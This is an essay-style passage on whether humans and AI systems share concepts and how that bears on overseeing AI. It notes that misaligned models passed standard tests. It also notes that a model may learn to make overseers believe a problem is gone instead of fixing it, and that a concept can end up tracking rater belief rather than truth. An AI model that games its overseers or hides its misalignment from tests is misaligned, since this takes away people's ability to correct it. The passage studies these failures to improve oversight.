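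The behaviour of current AI systems gives this view some support. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes them as nice and somewhat naive, contrary to older predictions that training on imperfect rewards would give them alien goals. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that training on human text already teaches models norms of conduct. It compares their remaining failures to those of overstretched, poorly supervised employees and suggests similar remedies, such as clearer instructions and better review.

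The main reply is that correction depends on someone being able to find out that the system was wrong. The dog's handler can open the bag to check, but nobody can check in the vault. Accepting correction is also ambiguous in the same way as honesty, since "fix the problem" and "make the overseer think the problem is gone" can earn the same reward. The conditionally misaligned models also behaved adequately in every standard test. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* acknowledges that developers can now select for human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" quite easily, but expresses doubt that this will keep working for superintelligent systems. Shared concepts therefore matter most where systems do things that people can't check.

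### Three remedies

One remedy is to train networks on human similarity judgments, as AligNet does. This improved generalisation to new images, so it could make networks more likely to apply a concept to new cases as people would. But the judgments are based on what people can perceive. If a fake diamond looks exactly like a real one, people shown only pictures would group the two together, and the network would learn to do the same.

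Developers can also build labelled concepts into a network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A model for knee X-rays, for example, might estimate the size of bone spurs and the width of the joint before it grades the arthritis. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and see how the grade changes. This gives people more control than similarity training does, but they have to list and label the concepts in advance, and the model can't use any concept they leave out. A unit may also learn something other than the concept it is labelled with. A unit called "diamond present", trained on people's answers, could track whether people would think the diamond is present rather than whether it is.

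The third remedy is to invent new words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines need new language for concepts that only one side has. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a word to a language model's vocabulary. They train only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers. They then ask the model what the word means, and check its answer by replacing the word with this explanation in a prompt to see whether the effect is the same.

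Some of the explanations show how different a model's associations can be from people's. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a word for single-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. Few people would see the connection, but asking for "a lack answer" made the model's replies much shorter. This approach is the most promising of the three for concepts that people don't already have, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves give some reason to think people can learn them. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, however, people chose what the examples had in common, so the method doesn't identify which machine concepts need a word.

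None of these remedies separates truth from the rater's beliefs unless the examples include cases where the two differ. Developers could add questions that experts once answered confidently but wrongly, and that later evidence settled, such as a diagnosis that an autopsy overturned. A model that had learned to repeat what experts believed at the time would get these wrong. A model that had learned to predict what experts will believe once the evidence is in would still get them right, and would differ from an honest model only on questions that evidence never settles.
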